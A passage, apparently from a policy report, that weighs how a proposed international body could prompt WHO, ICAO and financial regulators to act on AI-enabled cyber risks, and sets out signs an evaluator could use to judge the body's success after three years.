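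Even the fastest formal decision would be late. If the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow roughly tenfold by the time the Health Assembly voted. The Assembly's resolution also wouldn't require any hospital to install an update.

The written answer in month 6 may therefore be more useful than the agenda item. Staff at WHO and ICAO can send advice to national authorities without waiting for a resolution, so the body should ask them what they can do immediately. WHO might tell health ministries which kinds of equipment to disconnect from the internet first. ICAO could ask aviation authorities how long their airlines take to install urgent updates. If ten Board members thought the danger was serious enough, they could also demand a special session and have one by about month 5.

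The body would probably add least in finance. The FSB's chair already warned about AI's effect on cyber risk in 2026, so banks and their regulators would have little need for another report about it.

### Signs of success after three years

If the body began work with this finding, an evaluator in early 2030 could look for four signs. The thresholds below are judgements, not study results, and they assume the body has sent about ten findings to other organisations.

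| Sign | Encouraging result | What could mislead the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Findings answered | At least seven replies on time that accept, reject or set a date, with reasons | Polite replies with no decision |
| Agenda items opened | Debates in at least two organisations | Items that members list and then postpone, or that a government would have proposed anyway |
| Rules changed | At least one rule, standard or piece of official guidance that uses the body's findings | Changes that officials had already drafted |
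| No other likely explanation | One case in which the timing, the documents and the people involved all point to the body | Officials who praise the body out of courtesy, or a crisis that would have forced the change |

The fourth sign is the hardest to find and the most valuable. The 1947 trade union case would easily pass on the first three but do less well on the fourth, because the ILO's members had wanted a convention for twenty years.

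The body can make the evaluator's job easier by recording, before it sends a finding, what each organisation was already planning. It could also send similar findings to different organisations at different times, provided the delay put nobody at risk. If WHO acted soon after receiving a report, and ICAO acted only after receiving its own a year later, the reports would be a more likely cause of those actions than general news about AI.

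For the software flaws, suppose WHO published guidance on hospital repair times in the summer of 2028. The evaluator would check whether a draft existed before May 2027 and whether the guidance used the body's comparison with banks and airlines. A major attack on hospitals between those dates would weaken the body's claim to credit, unless WHO had already committed to the guidance in its written answer.

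Three years is long enough to judge the body by replies and agenda items, but barely long enough to judge it by rule changes, since on the timetable above ICAO would finish its first standard in month 33 at the earliest. If organisations had answered most findings seriously but changed few rules, governments could reasonably give the body another two years. If most findings had received no real answer and no outside organisation had debated any of them, more time would probably not help, and governments should close the body or change its powers.
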